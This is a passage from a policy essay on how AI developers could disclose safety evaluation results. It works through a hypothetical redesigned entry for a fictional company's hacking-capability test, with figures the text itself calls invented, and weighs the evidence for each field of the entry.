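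The figures in the same study were two years old when managers appeared to respond to them, so information can still be useful after a delay. As a compromise, a developer could send officials a full incident report within days, then publish a version without the dangerous details once it had fixed the problem. Officials would need to compare the two versions, because a developer could otherwise mislead the public while being candid with officials. Safety results that customers rely on should be published without delay, because a warning that arrives a year after a hospital has bought a model is too late to inform the purchase.

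### One safety result, rewritten

Larkfield's hacking result shows how these features could work together. In the redesigned entry below, the earlier model's score and the outside check are new inventions:

| Part of the entry | What Larkfield published | Redesigned entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 11 of 60 exercises completed, below the threshold of 20 | 34 of 60 exercises completed, above the threshold of 20 |
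| Test conditions | None given | The version on sale, with safeguards off; one attempt per exercise; one hour per attempt; a web browser and tools for running code |
| Change since the last model | None given | The previous model completed 15 of 60 under the same conditions |
| Who checked it | Nobody | An outside evaluator reran 20 exercises, chosen at random. The model completed 12 of them, against 11 in Larkfield's own run |
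| Decision it should inform | None given | Larkfield: delay release until the safeguards for models above the threshold are in place. Hospitals: don't let the model act on networks with patient records unless a person approves each action |

The line on test conditions has the strongest support. MMLU and FrontierMath scores changed depending on how people ran the tests, and the disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin suggests that many readers wouldn't ask about a missing time limit. The idea for the outside check comes from Gujarat, where random back-checks were part of a package that made auditors more honest. It is a judgement that 20 exercises are enough and that an evaluator could get the necessary access.

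The case for comparing a new model with the previous one relies on an analogy with factories, which seem to have responded to comparisons with their competitors. Comparing a company with its own past isn't quite the same. Larkfield also has to rerun the old model whenever it changes the test, because otherwise an increase from 15 to 34 might only reflect a longer time limit.

The case for the decision line rests mostly on judgement. Restaurant grades affected diners who were about to choose where to eat, but a hospital's purchase involves more people, more money and existing contracts. Ben-Shahar and Chilton also found that simpler privacy notices did not change behaviour, which is another reason for caution. A trial could give some hospital buyers the original entry and others the redesigned one, then compare the questions they ask and the restrictions they put on the model.

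If Larkfield wrote up all 80 of its safety results this way, it would produce another document that few people would finish. Full entries make most sense for results that are near or above a threshold, or that have changed sharply since the last model. The rest could go in the data file, with the same fields, for a regulator or researcher to search.
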